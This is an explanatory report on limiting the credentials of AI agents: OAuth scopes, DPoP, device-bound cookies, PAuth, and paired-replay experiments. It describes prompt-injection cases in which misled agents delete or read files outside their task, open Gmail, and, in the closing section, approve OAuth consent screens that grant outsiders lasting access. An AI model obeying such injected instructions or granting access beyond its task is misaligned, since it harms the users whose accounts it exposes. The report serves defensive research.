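A separate browser can become as useful as the user's own only by collecting logins. OpenAI's cloud browser accepted no credentials at first but later began keeping login sessions between tasks. Anthropic offers to copy over the user's cookies when its built-in browser first opens. Password managers for agents are meant to make signing in easier. Each new login makes the separate browser more useful, but it also gives an attacker who misleads the agent another account to exploit.

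Websites can often recognize and refuse a browser on a vendor's computer more easily than one on the user's own. OpenAI warns that a site may block its cloud browser even though the same site works normally for the user, and suggests that the user then open the page in their own browser. Some site owners object to agents even in the user's own browser, and Amazon has sued Perplexity over Comet.

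## The same request under broad and narrow credentials

The attacks on Operator, Comet and Atlas show what misled agents did with the logins they had, but what they would have done with fewer is an inference. Testing that inference is hard because a language model may choose differently each time it runs. If an agent with broad access deletes a file and one with narrow access does not, the narrow credential may have prevented the deletion, or the second agent may not have tried to delete anything.

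Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, avoided this problem by having the model choose once and then submitting that choice under several credentials.

### Paired replay

In the experiment, a model receives a task from its user, such as summarizing report.txt, and a list of tools it can call. It fetches the content, which comes with an injected instruction, such as an order to delete report.txt. The model then chooses its next request. The test software records this request and sends it to the service four times, each time under a different credential. Before each attempt it restores the files, mail and other data, so a deletion under one credential cannot affect the result under the next. Hagverdiyev calls this method paired replay. The four conditions are:

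- a broad bearer token, which has no limits on actions or resources and works for anyone who holds it
- a scoped token, which lists the actions and resources the task needs, such as reading report.txt
- a scoped token bound to its holder by DPoP, a standard that requires a fresh signature with every request
- a scoped token with an external policy checker, a separate program called Open Policy Agent that approves or refuses each request

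Hagverdiyev's definitions separate what the model chooses from what the service does. A request is q = (a, r, x), where a is the action, r is the resource and x is any further detail, such as the text of an email. Iₜ is the set of requests that task t permits, and Y(q, p) is the outcome of submitting q under condition p. Then:

C(q, t) = 1[q ∉ Iₜ]

H(q, p, t) = C(q, t) × 1[Y(q, p) = executed]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. C stands for compromise, meaning the model chose a request outside the permitted set. H stands for harmful execution, meaning the model chose such a request and the service carried it out. The credential affects only H.

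In Rehberger's test of Operator, for example, C was 1 when the agent went from the GitHub issue to the user's Hacker News settings. Without the Hacker News login, C could still have been 1, but H would have been 0.

### What five small models did

The experiment used 128 hand-written scenarios covering four domains (files, calendars, email and payments) and four kinds of attack: destroying data, disclosing it, causing an outside effect such as sending an email, and widening someone's access. Each combination had eight variants. Hagverdiyev ran each scenario ten times on each of five small models, all on a local computer. Seven of the 6,400 runs never reached the hostile content and 19 produced unusable requests, which left 6,374 valid decisions.

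| Model | Valid decisions | Choices outside the permitted set | Harmful executions, broad token | Harmful executions, each scoped condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |
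| All five | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 (25.9%) | 0 |

In one run, Gemma had permission only to read report.txt but followed an instruction to delete it. The service deleted the file under the broad token and rejected the request under the other three conditions. In another run, the task was to read inventory.csv and the injected instruction was to read payroll.csv. A token for reading files in general would not have helped, because reading was permitted and only the file was wrong, but the scoped token named only inventory.csv.

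The models chose 2,054 requests outside the permitted set, but 405 of these failed even under the broad token. Llama 3.1, for instance, once requested a calendar called "project-1", which the service could not find. Hagverdiyev rightly does not count these failures as successes for the scoped credentials. The failures also explain how Gemma could leave the permitted set more often than Llama 3.1 and still do less harm.

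### Why the scoped conditions scored zero

The zeros follow almost entirely from the definitions. An execution counts as harmful only if the service carries out a request outside the permitted set. The scoped services carry out only requests inside that set, so if the code works, they can't produce a harmful execution. Hagverdiyev says that zero is the expected result and that the contribution is the method of measurement.

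A bug, such as a careless comparison of file names, could still have produced a different number, so the result is a successful test of the software. The services also refused none of the 2,463 permitted tool requests that the models made after reading hostile content. This too is a test of the software, because the services checked requests against the same list that defined which ones were permitted.

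The definition of compromise depends only on the action and the resource, and the scoped services check only those two things. An agent that moved the right appointment to the wrong day would therefore count as neither compromised nor harmful.

The rates under the broad token are real measurements, although they depend on the models and attacks. The experiment also measured what the models did after a refusal, when each got one more decision. None of these second attempts did harm. Qwen continued safely in all 113 cases, while Mistral did so in only 83 of 154 with the plain scoped token. But "safely" includes calling no tool at all, and nobody scored the final answers. The experiment therefore shows that the scoped services stopped the deletions, but not whether the users got their summaries.

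Because the scoped result was always zero, paired replay also had no statistical advantage here. Let X be the outcome under the broad token and Y the outcome under a scoped one. In general,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

Pairing normally reduces the variance of the difference by raising the covariance. When Y never changes, Var(Y) and the covariance are both zero, so only Var(X) remains. In Hagverdiyev's simulations, drawing a new request for each credential gave an average error within 0.02 percentage points of that from paired replay. Pairing should be more useful for comparing two policies that each let some harmful requests through.

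### How far the results apply to browsing agents

The models had between three and eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents are likely to have. Hagverdiyev also tried two hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. They made 253 and 234 valid decisions after reading the hostile content, and none fell outside the permitted set. There were no compromised requests to replay, so this part of the study could not test the credentials. The attacks were simple one-line commands, and Hagverdiyev did not try stronger ones. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often current agents would do harm with broad access.

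A smaller test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for measuring how agents handle prompt injection. Llama 3.2 3B attempted three banking tasks and three calendar lookups, with and without injected text. By AgentDojo's own scoring, the injected text led to a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs under the broad policy and in none of 24 under the scoped policy. The model completed the user's task in only 5 of those runs under the broad policy and 6 under the scoped policy. Without injected text, it completed the task in 9 of 24 runs under each policy.

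Those low scores weaken the comparison. About a third of all runs ended because the model produced an invalid request, and in one of the six tasks it never reached the injected text. An agent that fails early has little opportunity to do harm. The scoped policy did not visibly reduce the agent's usefulness, but the agent was of so little use to begin with that a reduction would have been hard to detect.

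These agents also called tools instead of browsing, so each request named an action and a resource that the service could check against a list. Most websites have no such list for a browsing agent's task. The study is good evidence for using narrow tokens at services that offer them, but weaker evidence for any particular way of restricting an agent on an ordinary website.

Finally, the hand-written scenarios included the permissions, so someone had already worked out that summarizing report.txt requires permission to read that file and nothing else. For an assistant that receives a new errand every few minutes, software or the user would have to work out the permissions each time.

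### Predicting which permissions a task needs

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a classifier in September 2026 that reads a task description and predicts the necessary permissions before the agent starts. A language model had written 600 office tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task had a label listing the permissions it needed out of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

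The full system grants a permission only if the department may have it, the classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids it in combination with the others. Noyan scored the system by how much access it removed, compared with giving the agent all 15 permissions every time. Riskier permissions counted for more, with weights of 3, 2 and 1:

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

Limiting access by department removed 8.65 of these 31 points on average, or 27.9%. Adding the classifier raised the reduction to 26.15 points, or 84.4%. Companies usually grant access by role because adjusting an employee's permissions for every task would take too much work. Noyan argues that agents remove this obstacle, since their tasks arrive as text that software can read.

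The 84.4% is less impressive than it sounds, because the score also rises when the system removes permissions the task needs. A system that granted nothing would get 100%. The classifier alone scored 84.2%, and the department limits added 0.2 points only by taking necessary permissions away from two tasks. With both in place, 23% of the test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, compared with 21% for the classifier alone.

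Noyan set two conditions for practical use before running the experiments. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and at least 90% of the permissions granted should be needed (a precision of at least 0.90). No version met both conditions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, given six examples, withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. At the corresponding setting, the trained classifier withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. A personal assistant that stopped in a fifth of errands to ask for more access would be a serious nuisance, and users might well respond by granting it everything.

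The rules about combinations of permissions did not change the classifier's output. Noyan then tested them without the classifier, as a fallback in case an attacker got past it. They removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted access in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. One rule stopped any agent that could read uploaded files from making web requests. Every department had permission to read uploaded files, so the rule blocked 28 of the 90 data and analytics tasks, though those 28 needed the web and no uploaded file. Noyan suggests applying such rules only when an agent tries to use both permissions, but did not test this.

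All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study does not measure how the system behaves under attack. The classifier chooses the agent's permissions before the agent opens any web page, so a prompt injection on a page cannot make it grant more. But if an attacker can influence the task description itself, for instance through an email the user pasted in, the classifier may grant whatever permissions the attacker's text seems to require. Noyan leaves adversarial descriptions for future work.

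### When someone steals the token

An attacker who copies an agent's credential does not need to mislead the agent. Customers of Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams owned by the software company Salesloft, found this out in August 2025. They had connected Drift through OAuth to other services, especially Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google report, describes how an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The theft began by August 8 and continued until at least August 18. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. According to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, the attacker targeted more than 700 Drift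 customers. The tokens were valid, and the attack involved no prompt injection or flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

The limits on the tokens contained some of the damage. On August 9 the attacker also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that the attacker could have reached only accounts that had been connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company.

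In Salesforce, however, the permitted data contained credentials for other systems. The attacker searched the exported records for passwords, Amazon cloud access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A token whose scope restricts it to one service can still expose passwords for others if people have pasted them into support tickets there.

The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, but its token still worked and wasn't due to be retired until the end of August. The attacker used it to take customers' names, contact details and the text of some support cases. Okta, another security company that used Drift, had configured Salesforce to accept the token only from approved network addresses, so the attacker's attempts failed. In *The Salesloft incident* (2025), Okta describes the considerable effort this took and complains that many services don't offer the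 option. A list of addresses also suits a company's servers better than an agent on a laptop that moves between networks.

### What DPoP adds

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines a standard that ties a token to a cryptographic key instead of a network address. The application creates a private key for making signatures and a public key for checking them, and the server that issues the token binds it to the public key. With every request, the application sends a small signed proof that covers the type of request, the address it goes to, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The service refuses the request if the signature or any of these details is wrong, so a thief who has the token but not the private key cannot use it.

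The standard says that a proof is not an access control mechanism by itself. It shows that the sender holds the key, but not whether the user wanted the request. When a model obeys an injected instruction, the agent's own software signs the resulting request, so the proof is valid. A broad token with DPoP would therefore have let through the same 1,649 harmful requests in Hagverdiyev's experiment. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which would typically contain the new date in a request to move an appointment.

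DPoP did no better than a plain scoped token in the main experiment because it involved no theft. Hagverdiyev tested theft separately in eight cases, including a stolen token without its key and a copied proof. The software handled all eight correctly.

David Bradbury, security chief at Okta, which sells products that support DPoP, told CyberScoop that DPoP could have avoided the central problem in the Drift theft. That depends on where Drift would have kept its private keys. Salesloft said in a statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, that the attacker got into its GitHub account and then into Drift's Amazon cloud environment, where they obtained the tokens. If the keys had been ordinary files in the same place, the attacker could probably have taken them too.

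Hardware that never releases the keys would have made the theft harder. But Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can run code inside the application can still make it sign new proofs while it is online. With such hardware, the attacker would have had to work through Drift's own systems, where Salesloft might have noticed sooner and could have shut the attacker out.

### Device-bound session cookies

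Thieves can copy session cookies too, and Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a similar remedy for browsers. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains how it works in Chrome. At login, the browser creates a key pair in the computer's security hardware, which does not let the private key out. The website then issues a short-lived cookie, and to get the next one, the browser must prove that it still has the key. The rest of the site can keep using cookies as before.

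A stolen cookie still works until it expires, but the example cookie in W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer* lasts ten minutes, whereas an ordinary session can last weeks. Ackerman and colleagues report that Google has seen a significant reduction in session theft where it uses DBSC, but they give no figures.

This protection does little against an agent that misuses a session in the user's own browser. In the Comet attack, the agent opened Gmail on the user's computer, where the browser would have renewed a device-bound cookie automatically. The draft standard, W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), also excludes from its scope attackers who are active on the device, because any program running as the user can probably still get the hardware to sign.

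However, DBSC may make it harder to move logins between browsers. For example, if a user imported a device-bound cookie into Claude Cowork's built-in browser, the cookie would presumably stop working at the next renewal because that browser does not have the key. The user would then have to log in again there or let the agent work in their everyday browser.

For now this would affect few sites, mainly Google's own accounts. In May 2026, Google Workspace announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that the protection was on by default in Chrome for Windows, including for personal accounts. Belfiore (2026) reported in *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session* that Google extended it to Macs in August. The web security service Report URI has offered it at every login since September 1. In *We rolled out Device Bound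 Session Credentials to every Report URI login*, Helme (2026) says he believes this was one of the first production deployments outside Google.

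## Why an OAuth scope is wider than the task

The scoped tokens in Hagverdiyev's experiment specified the exact file the agent could read. Large services seldom offer such narrow tokens. Suppose a user asks an agent to "transfer $100 to Bob", and her bank gives applications access through OAuth. The agent will probably receive a token for making transfers in general, not one limited to Bob or to $100.

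### The OAuth exchange step by step

Hardt divides the work among four parties. The resource owner is the user. The client is the application that wants access, in this case the agent's software. An authorization server issues tokens, and a resource server holds the account and acts on requests. At a bank with a scope called "transfer", the exchange would go like this:

1. The agent's developer registers the software with the bank. The bank assigns it an identifier, and the developer supplies the web address to which the bank should send users back.
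2. When the user asks for the transfer, the software opens the bank's authorization page in her browser. The request contains the software's identifier and the scope it wants, "transfer".
3. The bank signs the user in and shows a consent screen, which might ask whether the agent may make transfers from her account.
4. If she agrees, the bank sends her browser back to the registered address with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
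5. The software sends the code straight to the bank, proves its own identity and receives an access token. This extra step keeps the token out of the browser, where others might get hold of it.
6. The software asks the bank's API to transfer $100 to Bob and attaches the token. The bank checks that the token is valid and covers transfers, then moves the money.
7. The token expires after a period the bank chooses. If the bank also issued a refresh token, the software can exchange it for a new access token without asking the user again.
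8. The user can end the agent's access early by revoking it at the bank.

The user gives her consent in step 3, but the bank doesn't receive the amount or Bob's name until step 6. The same token would also work for a transfer of $5,000 to someone else until it expires.

Under Hardt's OAuth standard, a scope is a string of characters, and each service decides which strings it accepts and what they permit. How closely a token's permissions fit the task therefore depends on the service.

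### Operators and operations

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, which is a kind of action such as TRANSFER, from its operands, which are details such as the amount and the recipient. An operation combines the two. OAuth scopes grant operators, whereas "transfer $100 to Bob" describes an operation.

The user's instruction is very specific, but the bank can ask her only whether the agent may make transfers. She has to grant that permission or do without the agent. Sharma and colleagues also constructed requests that kept the right operator but changed an operand, for example by redirecting a payment. A scope would have allowed all of these requests, so an attacker can do a great deal of damage without exceeding the agent's permissions.

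The gap between scope and task matters more for some tasks than for others. A transfer token can put the whole balance at risk, while a calendar token that shows only the user's busy times leaves an attacker few details worth changing.

### Finer scopes

Sharma and colleagues think the bank could not solve this by offering narrower scopes, such as one for transfers up to $500. Each combination of operands, such as amount and recipient, would need its own scope, so ten ranges of amounts and fifty recipients would require 500 scopes. A range also permits amounts the user did not specify. Some values are also unknown when the user consents. If she asks the agent to pay "a quarter of my Citi balance", a scope written in advance cannot specify the amount.

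The bank could accept a limit as a parameter instead of defining 500 separate scope names. Macaroons, a kind of token that Sharma and colleagues discuss, carry conditions such as a maximum amount of $100. A $500 limit is wider than the task, but it is much better than no limit. If the account holds $20,000, one misdirected transfer could take at most a fortieth of it. The bank would also have to limit the number of transfers, or forty of them could empty the account.

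Sharma and colleagues class such a cap as access control, a limit that someone sets in advance and that applies to every task. They want authorization to depend on the particular instruction, so that an agent told to pay $100 cannot pay $499. A bank could use both. The cap may be enough for a user who mainly wants to avoid a large loss.

### Rich Authorization Requests

OAuth has had an extension for stating operands since 2023. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396, define a field called authorization_details, in which an application describes the access it wants. One of their examples is a payment of 45 euros to a merchant. A request to pay Bob could look like this:

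```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "100.00" },
  "creditorName": "Bob",
  "creditorAccount": "(Bob's account number)"
}
```

The bank builds its consent screen from these details, so the user sees the amount and the recipient before she approves. It then issues a token for that payment and enforces the limits when the agent uses it. The bank decides whether the token permits one such payment or several, because the standard lets each service define what most fields mean.

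For "transfer $100 to Bob", this seems to remove most of the excess permission. Sharma and colleagues object that every call still needs its own grant, so a longer task requires a series of approvals. They also point out that every value must be known at authorization.

The first objection seems too strong. A single request can contain several objects, and Lodderstedt and colleagues give an example of a request to read account information and make a payment. The user could approve both on one screen. The second objection is harder to answer. For the Citi payment, the agent could first get permission to read the balance and then ask to pay the exact sum. One extra prompt is tolerable for a single payment, but a task in which each step depends on the last would need many.

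The extension also takes some care to use. If an application lists "read" and "write" with "contacts" and "photos" in one object, it requests all four combinations. To request only reading contacts and writing photos, it has to send two separate objects. Lodderstedt and colleagues could not offer a general method for deciding whether one request asks for more than another, because that depends on how each service defines its fields.

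Developers also have to find out which kinds of request a service accepts. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard defines no machine-readable way to describe these, so developers rely on separate agreements. Zehavi, of Raiffeisen Bank International, proposes a way for software to look up the kinds of request a service accepts. A general-purpose agent would need something like this to deal with a bank its developer had never contacted.

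### Confirming every call

An agent could instead ask the user to approve every call and show her the values it would use. This works well for a single transfer, since "Send $100 to Bob?" is easy to check. Sharma and colleagues argue that it fails for longer tasks. Of the 100 tasks in their test, 44 needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. Some prompts would contain intermediate values that the user never mentioned, such as the balance from which the agent calculated a payment. The researchers expect users to tire of the prompts and turn on automatic approval.

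An agent could ask the user about only the calls that matter, for example by reading the balance freely and stopping before paying, but it is not always clear in advance which calls those are. In the Comet attack, reading one email was enough to give away a login code. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes a system called Janus that asks selectively. Janus first applies standing rules, then passes the remaining calls to a permission assistant, which can consult the user.

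### How PAuth derives the expected call

Sharma and colleagues propose doing without scopes. In their system, PAuth (Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization), the user submits a task and signs its text cryptographically so that the agent cannot alter it. Each service then works out for itself which calls the task should produce. It carries out those calls when the agent makes them and asks the user about any others.

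Given the instruction "transfer $100 to Bob", the bank would expect only a $100 transfer from the user's account to Bob's. If the agent requested $5,000 or named another recipient, the bank would ask the user about that exact transfer.

A service works out what to expect from a task in three stages. First, a language model at the service translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python, which can call tools, do arithmetic and test conditions but cannot contain loops. If the model's output breaks these restrictions, the service tries up to two more times, and if those attempts also fail, it authorizes nothing for the task. Next, ordinary software finds the parts of the program that affect the service's own call and discards the rest. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice, after program slicing, a technique for finding the statements that affect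 a chosen variable. Finally, the software turns the slice into rules for checking each request.

Only the first stage uses a language model, and that model does not read web pages, so Sharma and colleagues conclude that nobody can inject instructions into it. But the model also receives descriptions of the tools at every connected service, and a hostile service may still be able to inject instructions by writing a misleading description.

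### A quarter of the Citi balance

Suppose the user owes money on a Citi credit card and asks the agent to "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account". The slice that Chase derives is, in slightly simplified form:

Chase.transfer(user, Citi, Citi.getBalance(user) / 4)

Chase does not know the Citi balance, and it cannot rely on the agent to report it honestly. Citi therefore returns the balance in an envelope, which joins a value to a symbolic record of where the value came from:

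⟨400, Citi.getBalance(user)⟩

Citi signs the envelope, and the agent attaches it to its request to Chase. Chase checks the signature, puts the balance of 400 into the slice and gets 400 / 4 = 100. It then allows a payment of $100 to Citi, but rejects $101 to Citi or $100 to anyone else. If the agent changed the balance to 404 to justify paying $101, the signature would no longer match.

More generally, let E be the values from all envelopes with valid signatures. A service accepts a call f(v₁, …, vₙ) if one of its rules for f satisfies

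g(E) = true and vᵢ = eᵢ(E) for every i from 1 to n

Here eᵢ is the expression the rule gives for operand i, and g contains any conditions the user set. In another version of the example, the user wants to pay only if the balance is over $1,000. Chase would accept a $300 payment if the balance were $1,200, but if it were $400, Chase would not accept any payment without asking her.

Some values have no such formula. If the user tells the agent to send a report to the third address in a contacts file, a language model has to read the file, and its output could be anything. PAuth marks the address with a placeholder that matches no value, so the email service asks the user. The agent can avoid this question by reading the file first and proposing a new version of the task with the address filled in and highlighted. The user then checks and signs the new version.

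PAuth restricts the agent more than a capability for the dentist appointment alone would. With that capability, a misled agent could still choose the wrong day, but under PAuth the calendar could reject any day except Friday. If the new time depended on opening hours that the agent had read on the practice's website, though, the user would probably have to confirm it.

### The AuthBench test

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on AuthBench, a set of 100 tasks they built from AgentDojo's simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks and five shopping tasks of their own. They also wrote 634 adversarial calls. Some changed an amount or a recipient, some used a tool the task did not need, and some skipped a condition such as a spending limit. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. When PAuth blocks a call, the service would ask the user. The results were the same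 in AgentDojo and in OpenClaw, an agent program that users run themselves.

The accuracy of the translations is more informative than the 634 blocked calls. Once a service has the right rules, ordinary software can reject $101 where only $100 is allowed, but it was less certain that a language model would translate the tasks correctly. GPT-4.1 translated all 100 correctly, and two of the researchers checked the slices by hand. Three other models made no mistakes on smaller sets of tasks. Translation cost an average of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service has to pay this separately.

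But the researchers had reworded the tasks first. With AgentDojo's original wording, only 71 of the 100 ran without a question to the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to a file or web page. One task was to "check and update my rent payment", and the reworded version adds that the rent should be 1200.00. In real use, the agent would do this rewording, and someone may have misled it by then. If it took the new rent from a forged letter, the task the user signs would contain the forged amount, and PAuth depends on the user noticing it.

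### What PAuth assumes

Sharma and colleagues explicitly assume that the user reviews every task carefully and that the text she sees is the text she signs. Each service must have an API for the action and a language model good enough to translate the task. The paper cites NLWeb, a Microsoft project that gives websites natural-language interfaces, as a sign that such models are spreading. Each service must also report its own data truthfully, such as Citi reporting a Citi balance, and stop an agent from replaying an approved call in a different session.

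The PAuth paper also assumes that the task is unambiguous. It argues that ambiguity is a separate problem because OAuth grants too much even when the instruction is clear. That is true, but an unclear instruction is a bigger problem with PAuth than with OAuth, because in PAuth the text of the instruction is the permission. In one test task, the user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The slice finds the first recent incoming payment of exactly 10.00 and sends the money back to whoever made it. If a stranger had also sent 10.00, the refund could go to the stranger, and every check would pass.

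*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues more broadly against relying on natural language alone, citing mistaken instructions, prompt injection and the difficulty of auditing. It proposes converting instructions into structured permissions that people can review. PAuth also produces structured rules, but the user approves only the sentence. For a large payment, it might help to show her the rules in plain words.

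Checking the task also reduces the user's privacy, because every service that checks it has to read it. If the user writes "pay the clinic $100 and tell my sister the test was negative", her bank receives the whole sentence. Sharma and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since a service has to see the task to check whether the agent is following it.

Services could adopt the system one at a time. For less sensitive sites, an organization could run a trusted proxy that holds ordinary OAuth tokens and forwards only the calls that fit the task. The site would not have to change, but anyone who took over the proxy could use its tokens for everything their scopes allow.

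### Matching scopes to tasks by meaning

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) keeps OAuth's scopes but changes how a server grants them. A trusted proxy captures the user's request and passes it to the authorization server. When the agent asks for scopes, a language model at the server judges whether each one suits the user's request. In the paper's example, the user wants a list of search services in a cloud account, and the agent asks for permission to list both search services and subscriptions. An ordinary server would grant both if its settings allowed them, but this one should refuse permission to list subscriptions.

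To test the idea, El Helou and colleagues collected 352 tools from 12 public servers and had GPT-4o write tasks that required one, two or three of them. They mixed appropriate requests with inappropriate ones. The language model judged requests with an accuracy of 0.96 for tasks that needed one tool, 0.86 for two, and 0.72 for three.

The errors at three tools were mostly refusals, and the model approved only 57% of the necessary tools. A task can fail if even one is missing. If the three decisions were independent, the chance of getting all three would be

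0.57³ ≈ 0.19

so about 81% of the tasks would lack something they needed. El Helou and colleagues report a rate of 78%. The model did better on a public set of tasks that spelled out each step, with an accuracy of 0.82 at three tools. Noyan's classifier, which also predicted permissions from task descriptions, had similar trouble with withheld permissions.

Even a perfect match would leave the operands open. For "transfer $100 to Bob", the server would grant the transfer scope and refuse access to email. The table shows what a misled agent could then do without another question to the user, compared with the other proposals:

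| What the agent holds | Send Bob $5,000 | Send a stranger $100 | "A quarter of my Citi balance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer scope, matched to the task | Yes | Yes | Works, but nobody checks the amount |
| Scope for transfers up to $500 | No | Yes | Works if the amount is $500 or less |
| Rich Authorization Request for $100 to Bob | No | No | Needs a new request once the agent knows the balance |
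| PAuth | No | No | Works, and Chase checks the amount |

### Sites without APIs

All of these designs require a service that accepts requests from programs. Sharma and colleagues treat a missing API as a limit on what the agent can do, separate from authorization. But a missing API is often the reason to use a browsing agent. The dental practice, for instance, issues no tokens, so there is no scope to narrow and nothing for a proxy to hold.

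More services are becoming available to programs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. These tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to services. But according to Zhou and Zhang, MCP standardizes only coarse scopes. Its authorization rules build on OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth that was still a draft in September 2026 (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*).

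### Coarse scopes at Google and Microsoft

Even when a large provider offers scopes, the narrowest one that is enough for the task can still be very wide. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) gives the example of a travel feature that looks for itineraries in flight confirmation emails. The only suitable scope in Gmail's API covers all of the user's messages.

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, worked from the tables in which Google and Microsoft list the operations each scope permits. Google's covered 517 APIs. Microsoft's covered Graph, its interface to users' mail, files and other organizational data. These are some of the smallest grants available for particular tasks:

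| Task | Scope that suffices | Operations it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service | bigquery | 286, including changes to data |
| The same | cloud-platform.read-only | 565, across 27 services |
| List account summaries in Google Analytics | analytics.readonly | 73 |
| List and create permission grants in Microsoft Graph | DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All | 11 |
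| The same | Directory.ReadWrite.All | 355 |

The BigQuery rows also show that there may be no narrowest scope. Xu defines a grant as sufficient if it permits every operation the task needs, and as smaller than another grant if it permits only some of the operations the other permits, and no others. Neither BigQuery scope is smaller than the other, because one permits changes and the other reaches more services. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph had no single smallest sufficient grant, compared with 3.2% on Google. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates could be quite different for tasks people actually give agents.

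Language models are already fairly good at choosing among scopes. Six leading models picked a grant with no smaller alternative in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, although in 22.1% another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. But choosing better cannot narrow the scopes themselves, so an agent that needs one piece of BigQuery metadata still gets permission for hundreds of operations it doesn't need.

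Applications built by people have the same problem. Li and colleagues examined 62 apps that use Google's OAuth scopes and judged that 50 requested more access than their functions required. They inferred what each app needed from its description because they did not have the source code. Some of the excess comes from developers requesting scopes their apps do not need. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding by Dimova and colleagues that 18.5% of OAuth deployments on the web do this.

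Access also tends to outlast the task. Of the 62 apps, 7 needed data only at installation, 36 only when the user did something, and 19 on a schedule. Yet according to Li and colleagues, most providers let an app keep its access until the app has gone six months without using it.

Providers have reasons to be slow in offering narrower scopes. If Google changes a scope, existing apps may break, so it has to support the old version for a long time. Apps also differ in what they need. One needs only the receipts in a mailbox, and another needs only the hotel bookings. Google added a Calendar scope that shows only when a user is free or busy, but it could not easily write a scope for every app.

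Li and colleagues limit an app's access without relying on the providers to do it. In their system, software on the user's phone or computer holds the broad token, retrieves the data, filters it and passes on only what the app has declared it needs. This could suit an agent that runs elsewhere and needs only flight confirmations. It would be less suitable for an agent that controls the same computer, because the design assumes the user's device is trustworthy.

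### Approving without reading

Narrow requests protect the user only if she refuses the bad ones. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read the requests carefully. One participant described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. The study also cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

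These numbers are suggestive, but neither shows how often people approve requests they should have refused. The first is self-reported, and people probably overestimate how careful they are. The 93% approval rate would be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that did not explain the effect of the action. Some users had turned on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Others saw a prompt to run a short command such as "python3 setup.py", and reading it carefully would not have helped them much, because the command looks routine but can run whatever code is in that file.

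People respond to what a request contains, at least when a researcher asks them to consider it. In a test with 100 participants, Li and colleagues found that users were 56% to 78% less likely to deny finer permissions than conventional ones. More people might therefore accept narrower scopes if a provider offered them.

PAuth would replace many prompts with one short text, which should reduce fatigue. But when a service blocks a call, it still asks the user whether to allow it. Vaguely worded tasks lead to these questions even without an attack, and a user who routinely says yes may also approve a $5,000 bank transfer to someone she has never heard of.

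## An agent that approves access requests on its own

OAuth depends on the account holder to approve or refuse each new request for access. A browsing agent in the user's signed-in browser can open the consent screen and approve the request itself. Even if its own token covers only a calendar, the agent could grant a stranger's application much wider access.

The new grant can also outlast the session. If an attacker tricks an agent into reading the user's mail, the reading stops when the user logs the agent out, but an application the agent has approved can keep its own access until someone revokes it.

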